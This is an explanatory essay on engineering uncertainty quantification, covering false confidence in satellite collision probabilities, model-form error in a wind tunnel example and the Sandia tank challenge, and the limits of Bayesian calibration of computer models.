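With an error of 10 metres and an estimated miss of zero, the operator sees a collision probability of 0.39 and would presumably move the satellite. With an error of 1,000 metres and the same estimate, the probability is 0.00005. This is below the 1 in 10,000 threshold at which NASA's collision-risk team sees good evidence of a potential collision, according to *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024). Worse tracking has made the encounter look safer, an effect engineers call probability dilution. The larger error spreads the probability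 over a wider area, so less of it falls within the small circle that counts as a collision.

Balch and colleagues note that dilution would make sense if the uncertainty were aleatory. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide and one fires a faulty thruster in a random direction. The larger the random push, the more likely they are to miss. But a poor measurement does not change the satellites' paths, so it does not make a miss more likely.

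They call the resulting problem false confidence. When the tracking error is ten times the two objects' combined radius, the calculation always gives at least a 99.5 percent chance of safety, even if they are about to collide head-on. Larger ratios are normal, because tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

Their theorem generalises the example. It applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over an unknown continuous quantity θ, provided the density has a finite maximum. For any true value of θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set of values A that does not contain θ and for which

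Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p.

Bel(A) is the belief the method assigns to A after seeing the data, and Pr is the chance over random errors in the data. With α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, for instance, some false statement will receive at least 99 percent belief at least 99 percent of the time.

The proof starts with a small region around the true value. The belief in that region cannot exceed its area times the maximum density, so a small enough region receives almost no belief. Probabilities must add up to one, so almost all the belief goes to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region. In the satellite problem, the density is at most 1/(2πS²) and the collision circle has area πR², so the belief in a collision is at most R²/(2S²). For a radius R of 10 metres and an error S of 1,000 metres, this limit is 0.00005, regardless of the tracking data.

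An operator can act on very small probabilities, but no single threshold works for every tracking error. Balch and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.00044, which NASA's team had used to mark high-risk encounters. It caught 91 percent of head-on collisions when the error was ten times the combined radius, 65 percent when it was twenty times, and none above about 34 times. The rate of missed collisions can also be much higher than the threshold. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for a direct hit with a 10-metre radius and a 100-metre error. About 2 percent of them gave a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, so an operator using that threshold would have dismissed them.

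Balch and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that belief in a collision and belief in a miss add up to one. They draw a region around each satellite's estimated position that would contain the true position in, say, 99.9 percent of repeated measurements. If the two regions overlap, both beliefs are zero, and the operator should move the satellite or collect more data. If the regions are separate, the operator can treat the encounter as safe. If the errors are normally distributed, regions of this size would leave at most about 0.23 percent of impending collisions undetected.

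### The Bayesian replies

One reply is that the theorem proves very little by itself, because the false statement can be trivial. It does not matter if an analyst is 99.99 percent sure that a length is not within a micrometre of what turns out to be its true value. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of such statements is not alarming, and look for cases where they matter. They find severe cases when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one example, they estimate the ratio of two means, whose true value is 10, from 100 noisy measurements of each. More than 80 percent of the time, the Bayesian calculation gives no more than 5 percent probability to the range from 6 to 14. The mean in the denominator is tiny compared with the noise, so the data contain little information about the ratio.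 Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, gives a partial account of which statements the problem affects, but there is no complete account yet.

A deeper reply is that the probability can accurately measure how often encounters of a given kind end in a collision without indicating how often an operator would miss a real one. Suppose that, over many encounters, the true positions are spread evenly over a wide area. Among encounters with an estimated miss distance of zero and an error of 1,000 metres, about 1 in 20,000 will then end in a collision, just as the calculation predicts. An operator who acts only when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 will ignore all of these encounters, including those that end in a collision. The theorem is about missed collisions, because it fixes the truth and varies only the data.

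*A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts the theorem but grants that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities, those assigned before seeing the data, are real and part of the model. *Space Oddity?* (2021) also treats dilution as the natural behaviour of an estimate when the data become noisier. A sensible Bayesian would compare the consequences of a manoeuvre with those of a collision, and consider whether to wait for better tracking, rather than treat a probability of 0.00005 as proof of safety.

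But this defence needs a realistic prior, and the standard calculation does not have one. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that the usual collision probability is a Bayesian result that assumes every miss vector on an infinite plane is equally likely. This flat prior puts nearly all its weight on enormous miss distances, even though it looks neutral. Random error in two dimensions already makes the squared measured distance too large by 2S² on average. The flat prior adds another 2S² when it should subtract that amount.

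Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accordingly blame the combination of a vague prior and a non-linear quantity. They calculate a distribution for the miss distance directly from how the measured distance varies. In one case the combined radius is 2, the true distance is 1.99, the measured distance is 5 and the error is 2.5. The Bayesian 90 percent interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and just excludes a collision, while theirs runs from 0 to 8.63 and includes one. Over repeated measurements of this near-grazing collision, their distribution gives more than 95 percent confidence to a miss only about 5 percent of the time, however noisy the data. This does not refute the theorem, since their distribution still gives high confidence to some false statements about tiny regions. But it rarely gives high confidence to a false prediction of a miss, which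 is the error the operator cares about.

Another remedy is a better prior. A post on a statistics blog, *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), argues that priors meant to contain no information produce conclusions that are too strong, and that a more informative prior gives weaker, more plausible ones. For satellites, this would mean estimating the distribution of true miss distances from past encounters. Morris and colleagues tried this with data from the Hubble Space Telescope, but the fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their implementation. They also see a more basic problem, which is that most recorded encounters have large miss distances, so the shape of the distribution near zero, which determines the risk, depends mainly on the formula the analyst chooses.

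I think the flat prior is more to blame than probability itself. But the theorem shows that a high probability of safety can result from poor data alone, so anyone who receives such a number should ask how large the measurement error was.

### When the range is too wide to use

A more cautious rule would require satellite operators to act more often. Hejduk and Snow used NASA's records from late 2018 to 2023 to estimate how often each rule would have called for action half a day before the closest approach. For spacecraft between 600 and 800 kilometres up, the collision-probability rule flagged about one event per spacecraft per year. A version of the rule from Balch and colleagues, with regions three standard deviations wide, flagged about 75. Between 350 and 500 kilometres, where air drag makes orbits harder to predict, the figures were about 8 and 248. Few operators could move a satellite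 that often and still do useful work with it.

Hejduk and Snow point out that a rule requiring action whenever a collision is possible would always require action, because an untracked fragment could hit a satellite at any time. A NASA model put the number of objects of at least one centimetre in low orbit at about 300,000, of which stations track about 25,000. Operators can do nothing about the untracked ones. A decision rule therefore needs some judgement of how likely a collision is.

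Current practice may not be good enough either. Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that the collision probability can create a false sense of safety, although they conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others. Morris and colleagues calculated that the current threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch, on average, 71, 39 and 70 percent of direct hits by tracked objects for three NASA missions. They compared this with a rule that assumes a direct hit and dismisses an encounter only if the data would be very surprising under that assumption. If set to miss one direct hit in 10,000, the rule would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. If set to miss one in ten, it would still catch a larger share than the current threshold did for any of the three missions. Operators therefore have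 options between ignoring dilution and moving the satellite every few days.

A second weakness of ranges is that their ends are also assumptions. In the load example, the upper bound of 0.023 depends on the mean being no higher than 110. If the mean is 115, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.067, about three times that bound. An engineer can guard against this by widening the interval for the mean, but doing so also widens the range of probabilities.

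Some methods let an analyst use partial knowledge without inventing a full distribution. Helton and colleagues describe several, including evidence theory, which assigns probabilities to whole ranges. Suppose an expert assigns 70 percent probability to a mean load between 95 and 105, and can say only that the remaining 30 percent belongs somewhere between 90 and 110. Taking the best and worst cases within each range puts the probability of exceeding the limit between about 0.0002 and 0.011. This upper bound is half the earlier one, and no one had to say which values within a range are more likely.

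Whether the dispute matters depends on the requirement. If the requirement allows a probability of up to 0.03 that the load exceeds the limit, the structure passes whether the engineer uses the range or the Bayesian average of 0.0042. If it allows only 0.001, the structure fails on the average and the range is inconclusive. The two-loop calculation is more helpful in that second case than either summary, because it shows that the structure meets the requirement if the mean load is below about 99. The engineer can then measure the mean.

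## How do engineers put a number on model-form error?

Engineers need to estimate the error in their equations before they can widen a probability box to allow for it. The most direct way is to compare the prediction with the result of an experiment. But engineers usually want predictions for conditions that nobody has tested, so they also have to estimate how large the difference will be there.

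Roy and Oberkampf give a procedure for both steps and illustrate it with a wind tunnel example small enough to follow in full.

### A tunnel that must stay above 80 kelvins

In a high-speed wind tunnel, hot compressed air flows from a chamber through a narrow throat into a widening nozzle. There it expands, cools and accelerates, in this case to about eight times the speed of sound. Below 80 kelvins (about −193 °C), the air can start to condense, which degrades the flow and can damage the aerodynamic models under test. The engineers want 95 percent confidence that the air entering the test section will be at least 80 K when the chamber pressure is 20 megapascals (MPa), roughly 200 times atmospheric pressure.

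A single run of the computer model, with the chamber at 1,200 K and a test section 0.14 metres in radius, predicts 85.3 K, which is 5.3 K above the limit.

However, the chamber temperature varies from run to run. Its measured values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K, and Roy and Oberkampf treat this variation as aleatory. In this model, the downstream temperature is proportional to the chamber temperature, so its standard deviation is also 3.3 percent of its mean, or about 2.8 K. The downstream temperature would then fall below 80 K in about 3 percent of runs.

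The radius is uncertain for a different reason. A layer of slow air forms along the tunnel wall and narrows the passage for the rest of the air. The model treats air as frictionless and so leaves out this layer, which Roy and Oberkampf represent by adjusting the radius. Separate calculations give an effective radius of 0.14 metres if the layer flows smoothly and 0.13 metres if it is turbulent. Nobody knows which will happen at 20 MPa, or how far along the tunnel turbulence might begin, so they treat the radius as an interval, [0.13, 0.14].

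Roy and Oberkampf combine the two inputs with nested sampling, using ten radii in the outer loop and 100 chamber temperatures for each radius. A narrower passage expands the air less and leaves it warmer, at about 91 K for a radius of 0.13 metres. The smooth layer, which gives a radius of 0.14 metres, is therefore the worst case, and its curve forms the cold edge of the p-box. Counting only uncertainty in the inputs, the chance of the air falling below 80 K is at most about 3 percent, so the tunnel meets its requirement.

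The next contribution is numerical error. The program divides the tunnel into cells, and grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells give 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The second increase is a quarter of the first, as expected for this kind of program, so the results are converging to about 86.0 K. The result from the 128-cell grid, which Roy and Oberkampf use for everything else, is therefore about 0.69 K too low. They multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25 to get a numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K.

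### The area between two curves

To estimate model-form error, Roy and Oberkampf imagine three experiments, at chamber pressures of 7, 10 and 12 MPa. The wall layer is safely smooth at these lower pressures, which fixes the radius at 0.14 metres. At 10 MPa the ten measured temperatures range from 78.5 to 86.4 K and average 82.4 K, while the model predicts an average of about 85.3 K.

They compare the whole distributions as well as the averages. The prediction is a nearly smooth cumulative curve, F, and the ten measurements form a staircase, S. The area validation metric is the area between them:

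d = ∫ |F(T) − S(T)| dT.

The area between the curves is in kelvins. When one curve lies entirely to one side of the other, the area equals the difference between their averages. Here the area is 2.89 K, and for the tests at 7 and 12 MPa it is 3.1 and 2.8 K.

Roy and Oberkampf made these synthetic measurements by adding an assumed bias and random error to the output of their own model. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation, but it can't show that it gives the right answer for a real tunnel.

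The metric works even with very few measurements, but it ignores the direction of the error. The synthetic air is consistently colder than predicted, which is the dangerous direction, yet the procedure will widen the box equally on both sides. The metric also counts the thermometer's random scatter as model error, as Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, add that the area can be large either because the model is poor or because there are few measurements, and the area alone does not show which.

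Vague inputs, by contrast, can shrink the area. If an experimenter does not know the tunnel's radius, the prediction for that experiment is itself a p-box, and a measurement anywhere inside the box adds nothing to the area. A careless experiment can therefore make a model look better than a careful one would. Testing at low pressure avoids this problem because the radius is known there, but all the tests then take place well away from 20 MPa.

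### From 12 megapascals to 20

Roy and Oberkampf fit a straight line to the three areas, with the chamber pressure p in megapascals:

d = 3.518 − 0.0608p.

At 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K. They then calculate a prediction interval, the range that should contain one further measured area with 95 percent confidence if the straight line is the right form. Its half-width is

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (p − p̄)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²) = 12.71 × 0.0243 × 3.13 ≈ 0.97 K.

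Here s measures how far the three points scatter around the line, and n is the number of points. The square root grows as p moves away from p̄, the average tested pressure. The multiplier t would be about 2 with many points, but it is 12.71 here because fitting the line's slope and intercept to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter.

The procedure moves each edge of the p-box outward by the upper end of the interval, 2.30 + 0.97 = 3.27 K, and then by another 0.86 K for numerical error. Roy and Oberkampf conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of falling below 80 K is between 0 and 0.25. The tunnel fails its requirement, and they recommend a hotter chamber.

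Readers can check the upper figure by hand. The cold edge of the box now averages 85.3 − 3.27 − 0.86, or about 81.2 K, with a standard deviation of 2.8 K. A normal distribution with those values has about 34 percent of its area below 80 K, more than the reported 25 percent. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, since Roy and Oberkampf drew only 100 chamber temperatures for each curve, but the tunnel fails with either figure. By the same arithmetic, a mean chamber temperature of about 1,250 K would bring the worst case down to 5 percent if the model-form error stayed the same.

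Roy and Oberkampf contrast their approach with two older habits, which are to ignore model-form error altogether and to adjust the model's parameters until it matches the available data. Both hide the mismatch from whoever has to make the decision. In this example the mismatch is what changes the answer, since the inputs alone would have passed the tunnel and a finer grid would remove most of the numerical error. They also report that model-form uncertainty was "a dominant contributor" to the total in limited testing of the procedure, even for relatively accurate models. (The wind tunnel can't count as evidence for this, because they chose the size of the bias themselves.)

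### Three points and a falling line

The weakest step is the line, whose downward slope implies that the model gets more accurate as the pressure rises beyond the tested range. If extended, the line reaches zero error at about 58 MPa and then goes negative, which is impossible for an area. Roy and Oberkampf's general formula replaces negative values with zero.

There are no data above 12 MPa to test the line. A parabola also passes through the three points, and it turns upward at 15.5 MPa. At 20 MPa it gives 2.84 K, still inside the prediction interval, but at 30 MPa it gives 3.8 K, compared with the line's 1.7 K. Roy and Oberkampf say they chose a straight line for illustration and that other curves may suit other data. But three points are hardly enough to choose between curves.

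The prediction interval is supposed to compensate by widening with distance, but here the falling line cancels most of the widening. The total allowance for model-form error is 3.20 K at 12 MPa, 3.27 K at 20 MPa and 3.50 K at 30 MPa. Using the largest measured area, 3.1 K, would have added almost the same amount as the statistical procedure does at 20 MPa.

The interval also looks too narrow for the measurements behind it. The ten temperatures at 10 MPa have a standard deviation of 2.2 K, so their average is uncertain by about 0.7 K, and so is the area. Yet the three areas lie within about 0.02 K of the line, and the formula estimates the noise from those small deviations. If each area has an independent error of 0.7 K, the same formula gives a half-width of about 4 K at 20 MPa, even with the usual multiplier of 2. The upper limit on the chance of condensation would then be more than three-quarters.

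More experiments below 12 MPa would improve the estimates of the noise and the slope, but they would not show whether something new happens at higher pressure. That is a concern in this tunnel because every validation test had a smooth wall layer, while the layer at 20 MPa may be turbulent. The interval for the radius allows for turbulence narrowing the passage, but no experiment has checked whether changing the radius represents that effect adequately. Roy and Balch write that the extrapolation does not account for different physical phenomena at the new conditions, and suggest asking experts to estimate how the error might change.

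Predicting at 20 MPa involves two extrapolations, one of the model and one of its error. The model relies on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hold at any pressure, but the line used to extrapolate the error isn't based on physics. Roy and Oberkampf treat the two separately, and accept that beyond the tested conditions "one must conceptually abandon the notion of assessment of model accuracy". The 3.27 K is therefore an estimate of an unobserved error.

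### How far is too far?

Distance from the tests can be measured on a single scale when only pressure changes, but often there is no such scale. *Model Validation and Prediction* extends the falling-ball example to a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball, dropped from up to 60 metres. The task is to predict the fall time of a softball from 100 metres. The height is outside the tested range. Whether the softball is too is less clear, because its radius and density lie among those of the other three balls, but it differs from them in smoothness, which the model leaves out. A cautious engineer might trust the model only for the balls already tested, and a bolder one for any ball with a radius and density between theirs. The council called it an open question how to adjust uncertainty for such extrapolations.

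Other ways of estimating error can also be unreliable outside the range of the data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which covers computer codes for cooling nuclear reactors, warns that a correction learned in one range of conditions may not apply in another. Such corrections usually come from a flexible statistical curve, and these curves tend to have large errors outside the data. Haußmann and colleagues tried several machine-learning methods on a simple artificial curve. None gave fully reliable uncertainties when the test included points beyond the training data, because modelling assumptions dominated the predictions there.

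Engineers can test an extrapolation method if they know the true values at the untested conditions. *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019), a Virginia Tech thesis, did this for the lift and turning force on an aircraft wing section with several parts. It treated the results of a detailed fluid simulation as the truth and tested a much simpler theory of thin wings against them. It compared four methods, including the area metric, a modified version of it, and a Bayesian correction, on how well they gave narrow ranges that still contained the true value, both at the tested conditions and away from them. The modified area metric generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large, and the Bayesian correction did best when plentiful data covered the whole range of use.

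This result supports the area approach in the situation it was designed for, but it comes from one kind of system, and the simulated "reality" obeyed known equations throughout. Such a comparison can rank methods for errors that change with angle or flap position as a wing's do, but it offers little guidance about a phenomenon that appears only in the untested range.

Roy and Oberkampf list further cases that their procedure does not cover. Experimenters may have measured some outputs but not the one they need, such as pressures but not temperature. Most of the data may come from distantly related systems, such as separate components of a machine that nobody has tested whole. The procedure also misses wrong assumptions about the surroundings. If every test takes place in normal surroundings, the measured areas don't include the error that abnormal surroundings would cause, so a regression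 on those areas can't predict it.

For the first of these cases, *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) proposes checking whether the data constrain every part of the model to which the new prediction is sensitive, and whether the assumptions behind the extrapolation withstand attempts to challenge them. In one example, the paper uses data that include a moving mass of 2 units to support a prediction of the maximum velocity of a mass of 5. The true value had a reasonable probability under the model. This approach relies mainly on the engineer's argument that the physics carries over to the new case, and much less on a statistical fit to past errors.

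### The tanks of the Mystery Liquid Company

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a public exercise around these problems in 2014. In the exercise, a fictional company owns 450 pressurised storage tanks. One exceeded a safety specification in a routine test, although no tank has ever failed. Participants had to use the same measurements and computer program to estimate the probability of failure and advise whether the tanks could stay in service while the company ordered replacements.

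A tank counts as failing if the greatest stress in its wall exceeds the yield stress, at which the metal starts to deform permanently. The probability of failure had to be below 0.001. A team based mainly at Virginia Tech, including Roy and Oberkampf, applied a version of the wind-tunnel procedure. The team had little evidence, according to Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016) in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*. The evidence came from six tanks, and the yield stress was measured at ten places on only one of them, the tank that had exceeded the specification. The model covered only the straight part of each tank and could not represent uneven walls or damage. The team had no information about the climates where the tanks stood or the corrosion that the liquid might cause.

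Nobody had measured the stress in the walls either. Experimenters had measured only how far the walls moved under load, so this was the case of the unmeasured output that the original procedure does not cover. The team worked around it in three steps:

1. They ran the model 125 times and fitted a relation between wall movement and stress, then used it to convert the measured movements into stresses.
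2. They took ten of these stresses, from five places on the wall in two field tests, and found where each one fell in the model's predicted distribution for that place and test. They then read off the stress at the same percentile for a single place under nearly the conditions of interest. This pooled ten scattered values into one distribution.
3. They calculated the area between that distribution and the model's p-box, using a modified metric that keeps the two directions separate.

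The separate areas show that the model mostly underpredicted the stress. The area where the "measured" stress exceeded the prediction was 2,210 pounds per square inch (psi), and the area where it fell short was 21 psi. The team applied a safety factor because it had only ten values, which gave an allowance for model-form error from 1,878 psi below the prediction to 4,067 psi above it. They used this allowance without extrapolating it because the pooled data were for a liquid height of 51 inches, close to the nominal 50.

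The conversion in the first step weakens the test because it uses the model's own relation between movement and stress. If the model predicts movement well but gets the stress for a given movement wrong, the converted "measurements" will contain the same error, and the area will not reflect it.

Numerical error contributed the most to the total, at 24 percent of the predicted stress. Model-form error was also large, and both were larger than the uncertainty in the inputs. A finer grid would have reduced the numerical error, but on the program that the exercise imitated, one run on the finest grid would take 10,200 hours of processor time, compared with 105 on the grid the team used. The numerical error did not affect the verdict, because refining the grid always lowered the predicted stress, so the team widened the box only on the low side, away from failure.

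Choudhary and colleagues put the probability of failure between 0 and 0.0034. Since the upper end exceeds 0.001, they judged the tanks unsafe. They grant that someone could conclude from such a wide range that the tanks may be safe, but they think the decision-maker should ask what is causing the uncertainty. They also stress that their judgment depends strongly on the yield stress, for which they had little data.

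The verdict also depends on how the worst-case curves for the stress in the wall and the yield stress are combined, even if the data, the model and the allowance for model-form error stay the same. The team found the point where the two curves cross. At that stress, the chance of a higher wall stress and the chance of a lower yield stress are both 0.0034, which the team took as the greatest probability of failure. But a tank fails only if its own wall stress exceeds its own yield stress. If the two vary independently, the curves give a probability of about 0.0002, well inside the limit. If nothing is known about how they vary together, the probability could be as high as about 0.006.

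The teams' answers varied far more than that. Ten groups presented responses at the workshop (Hu, Carnes and Orient, *Introduction*). Hu's 2015 slides, *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, list results from six. Two gave probabilities of 0.0075 and 0.0068, with high uncertainty. A third gave a range from 0 to 0.0034. A fourth gave 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, with 99 percent confidence, and a fifth gave zero but described the simulation as having low credibility. The sixth declined to give a number because the data were too poor.

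With a failure probability of 0.0075, about three of the company's 450 tanks would fail under the maximum load, while with 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ almost certainly none would. A poster by Hu in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* records that participants also split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision.

In the slides, Hu describes all six responses as valid and says there is no "right" answer, so the exercise can't show which method was best. Schroeder, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, compared the five published responses and found that the teams differed significantly in how they approached every activity, from using data to validation. Since all the teams started with the same material, much of the spread in their answers must come from the analysts' own choices. The one range on Hu's list, from 0 to 0.0034, was meant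 to avoid debatable assumptions, but it excludes two of the other teams' answers.

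## Why does more data not reveal the error in a model's equations?

The teams in the tank exercise had few measurements. More data would have reduced the random scatter but might not have settled their disagreement. Even unlimited, noise-free measurements can leave it unclear how much of a mismatch between model and data comes from a wrong parameter value and how much from wrong equations. They also don't show how wrong the equations will be in conditions that nobody has tested.

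### A term for the model's own error

The best-known method for estimating a model's parameters and its discrepancy together dates from 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed treating each observation as a sum of three terms:

observation = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

The first term is the model's output. The noise is measurement error, which differs each time someone repeats a measurement. The model discrepancy, δ(x), stays the same however often someone measures at x, so averaging repeated readings removes the noise and leaves δ. (The original equation also multiplies the model's output by an unknown constant, which later accounts often drop.)

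At the time, analysts typically calibrated a model and then made predictions with the fitted values alone. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted to include the remaining uncertainty about θ in the predictions, and to correct for any mismatch that persisted even at the best-fitting values. One of their examples used data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

Since nobody knows the curve δ(x), a Bayesian needs a probability distribution over possible curves. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which gives δ a normal distribution at every x, usually centred on zero, and makes its values at nearby points similar. *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a Nuclear TALENT course text for nuclear physicists, explains the settings that control the process, including the typical size of δ and a correlation length, ℓ, which controls how quickly the curve can change. In a common version, the correlation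 between the values of δ at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). This is 0.88 for points half a correlation length apart, 0.61 at one length and only 0.01 at three. A measurement therefore provides a lot of information about the discrepancy nearby but almost none about it three or more correlation lengths away.

### A machine that loses work to friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tried the method on an invented machine, for which they knew every right answer. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of slides, gives many of the numbers. Someone puts an amount of effort x into the machine and gets out an amount of work y. The model is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work. The real machine also has friction, and produces

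y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

Friction makes almost no difference at very low effort, where the real curve has a slope of 0.65, the true value of β. At an effort of 4, the machine produces about 2.17 units of work, but the model with the true β predicts 2.6.

O'Hagan first fitted the line without δ, treating all the mismatch as noise. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets, for measurements spread evenly over three ranges of effort.

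| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations, and between six and seven with 91. The estimate has hardly moved, but the analyst has become much more confident in it. One estimate in the first column, 0.656, is close to the true value by luck, and a larger sample gave 0.611.

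The fitted slope is an average of the work the machine does per unit of effort, weighted towards the measurements at high effort. Work per unit of effort falls from 0.647 at an effort of 0.1 to 0.542 at an effort of 4, so no single slope fits the whole range. The standard deviation shrinks because the calculation treats every departure from the line as independent noise that averages out over many measurements, including the error from friction, which remains however many measurements are taken.

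In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model has two parameters and gives the temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), while the true curve is 10t/(1 + t²/10)^1.5. The true initial heating rate, θ₁, is 10, and the true temperature peaks at 12.17. With 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, the fit gave a fairly close heating rate of 10.57 but a peak of 19.4. With 91 observations between 0.4 and 4, it gave a much better peak of 11.85 but a worse heating rate of 12.77. Both values in the second fit were at least four standard deviations from the truth. Data that covered the peak improved the prediction of the peak, but partly by distorting the heating rate, which has a physical meaning.

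Adding δ to the straight-line model of the machine makes the uncertainty about β much wider. More data no longer make the analyst more confident in a wrong value, though the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. The corrected prediction at an effort of 1.5, which is inside the range of the data, is accurate and improves with more data. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that many researchers still consider this method a gold standard for predictions within the tested range.

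More data does not improve predictions outside the observed range in the same way. O'Hagan used data from efforts up to 4 to predict the work at an effort of 6. The prediction was acceptable, but more data did not improve it, and predictions at higher efforts were worse. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its average of zero, so the prediction returns to the fitted straight line while the real curve continues to bend away from it.

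### Many ways to split the same data

O'Hagan gives a very short argument for why unlimited data would not help. Let r(x) be the true behaviour of the system. Then

for any θ, choose δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ);

so f(x, θ) + δ(x) = r(x) for every x.

Every value of θ therefore fits perfectly with a suitable δ. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In the simple machine, r is 2.17 at an effort of 4. A β of 0.65 fits if δ is −0.43 there, a β of 0.5 fits if δ is 0.17, and a β of zero fits if δ is 2.17. Measurements between 0 and 4 can determine the sum of the two terms to any precision, but they cannot determine the size of each term.

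The division does not affect predictions for efforts between 0 and 4, because the sum is the same in each case. But if δ has fallen to zero at an effort of 10, the three values of β give predictions of 6.5, 5 and 0, while the real machine produces 4.33.

Data can still show that a model is wrong. For any fixed β, enough measurements will reveal that the real curve is not a straight line, although O'Hagan notes that this takes a lot of data even for this machine. But the measurements do not determine which straight line is physically correct, or where the curve goes beyond the measured range.

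An analyst who uses the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation still gets an estimate of β, because the prior distributions make some combinations of β and δ more probable than others. In most Bayesian problems, the prior matters less as data accumulate. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling* explains that here the prior for δ can still affect the parameter estimates however much data anyone collects. According to *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021), even the value being estimated depends on the correlation formula chosen for the Gaussian process. Two analysts with the same model and unlimited data could therefore get different parameters because one expected a smoother error.

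The settings of the Gaussian process can also be hard to determine from the data. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) tested this with simulated data, for which the true discrepancy curve was known. Even when the calculation started with that exact curve, it had difficulty determining the settings for the curve's size and smoothness, because quite different combinations of settings can fit a single curve about equally well.

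One response is to redefine the right parameter value. In L² calibration, which Tuo and Wu proposed in 2015, the target is the value of θ that minimizes the average squared difference between model and reality. For the simple machine, these targets are the values in the bottom row of the table. Each range has a single target, which data can be used to find, but the target changes with the range and is never 0.65. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) makes the general point that when the model is imperfect, the L² target need not be the true physical value. It also describes a method by Plumlee that prevents δ from reproducing the effect of a change in θ. For the simple machine, δ then cannot contain a part proportional to x, and with unlimited data the method leads to the same slopes as L² calibration.

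The discrepancy δ also depends on which value of β is treated as best. With the true value of 0.65, δ is zero at the origin and negative everywhere else. With 0.565, the best fit for efforts up to 4, δ is positive up to an effort of about 3 and negative beyond it. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistics package, states that the discrepancy has no "true" value and that analysts should treat it as a convenient way to represent a very complicated difference.

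### What has to be known in advance

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only after they put realistic knowledge about the error into the prior. An engineer who understands friction could reasonably expect the straight line to be right at very low effort and increasingly too high after that. O'Hagan's slides express this as four conditions on the Gaussian process:

- δ is zero at an effort of 0;
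- its slope is also zero there;
- δ is falling at an effort of 0.5;
- δ is falling at an effort of 1.5.

The second condition helps most in determining β. The slope of the real curve at the origin is β plus the slope of δ there. If the slope of δ is zero, β equals the slope of the real curve, and measurements at low effort can determine it.

However, even the correct β is not enough to predict the work at an effort of 6. The real machine produces exactly 3, but the straight line with the true β predicts 3.9. The line fitted to 91 observations between 0.1 and 4 has the wrong β, 0.571, yet its prediction of 3.43 is closer because the lower β partly accounts for friction. To predict well with the true β, the engineer also needs to know δ at an effort of 6, and conditions at 0.5 and 1.5 provide little information about that.

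O'Hagan calls the need for good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data "seriously challenging". Engineers learn about a model's error mainly by comparing the model with measurements or by understanding the physics it leaves out. They can't make that comparison where nobody has taken measurements. If they understood the missing physics well enough to predict its effect at an effort of 6, they could add it to the model and would need δ much less. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models* similarly says that in practice it is hard to specify exactly where a theory is valid.

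Some prior knowledge is less demanding to specify. The *KOH and BOH* text uses a Gaussian process in which the typical size of δ grows as a power of x. If the power is 2, the typical size of the error quadruples each time x doubles. This prior represents a belief that the model is more reliable at small x, and the modeler doesn't have to state the error's sign or exactly where it vanishes.

Li and Xiong's own method separates the error that remains at the true physical parameters from the error caused by using the wrong parameters. For each parameter, the analyst must choose a region and state in advance the average of the remaining error over it. Li and Xiong suggest assuming an average of zero when nothing better is available. They prove that the data can then determine a single answer once these averages are set.

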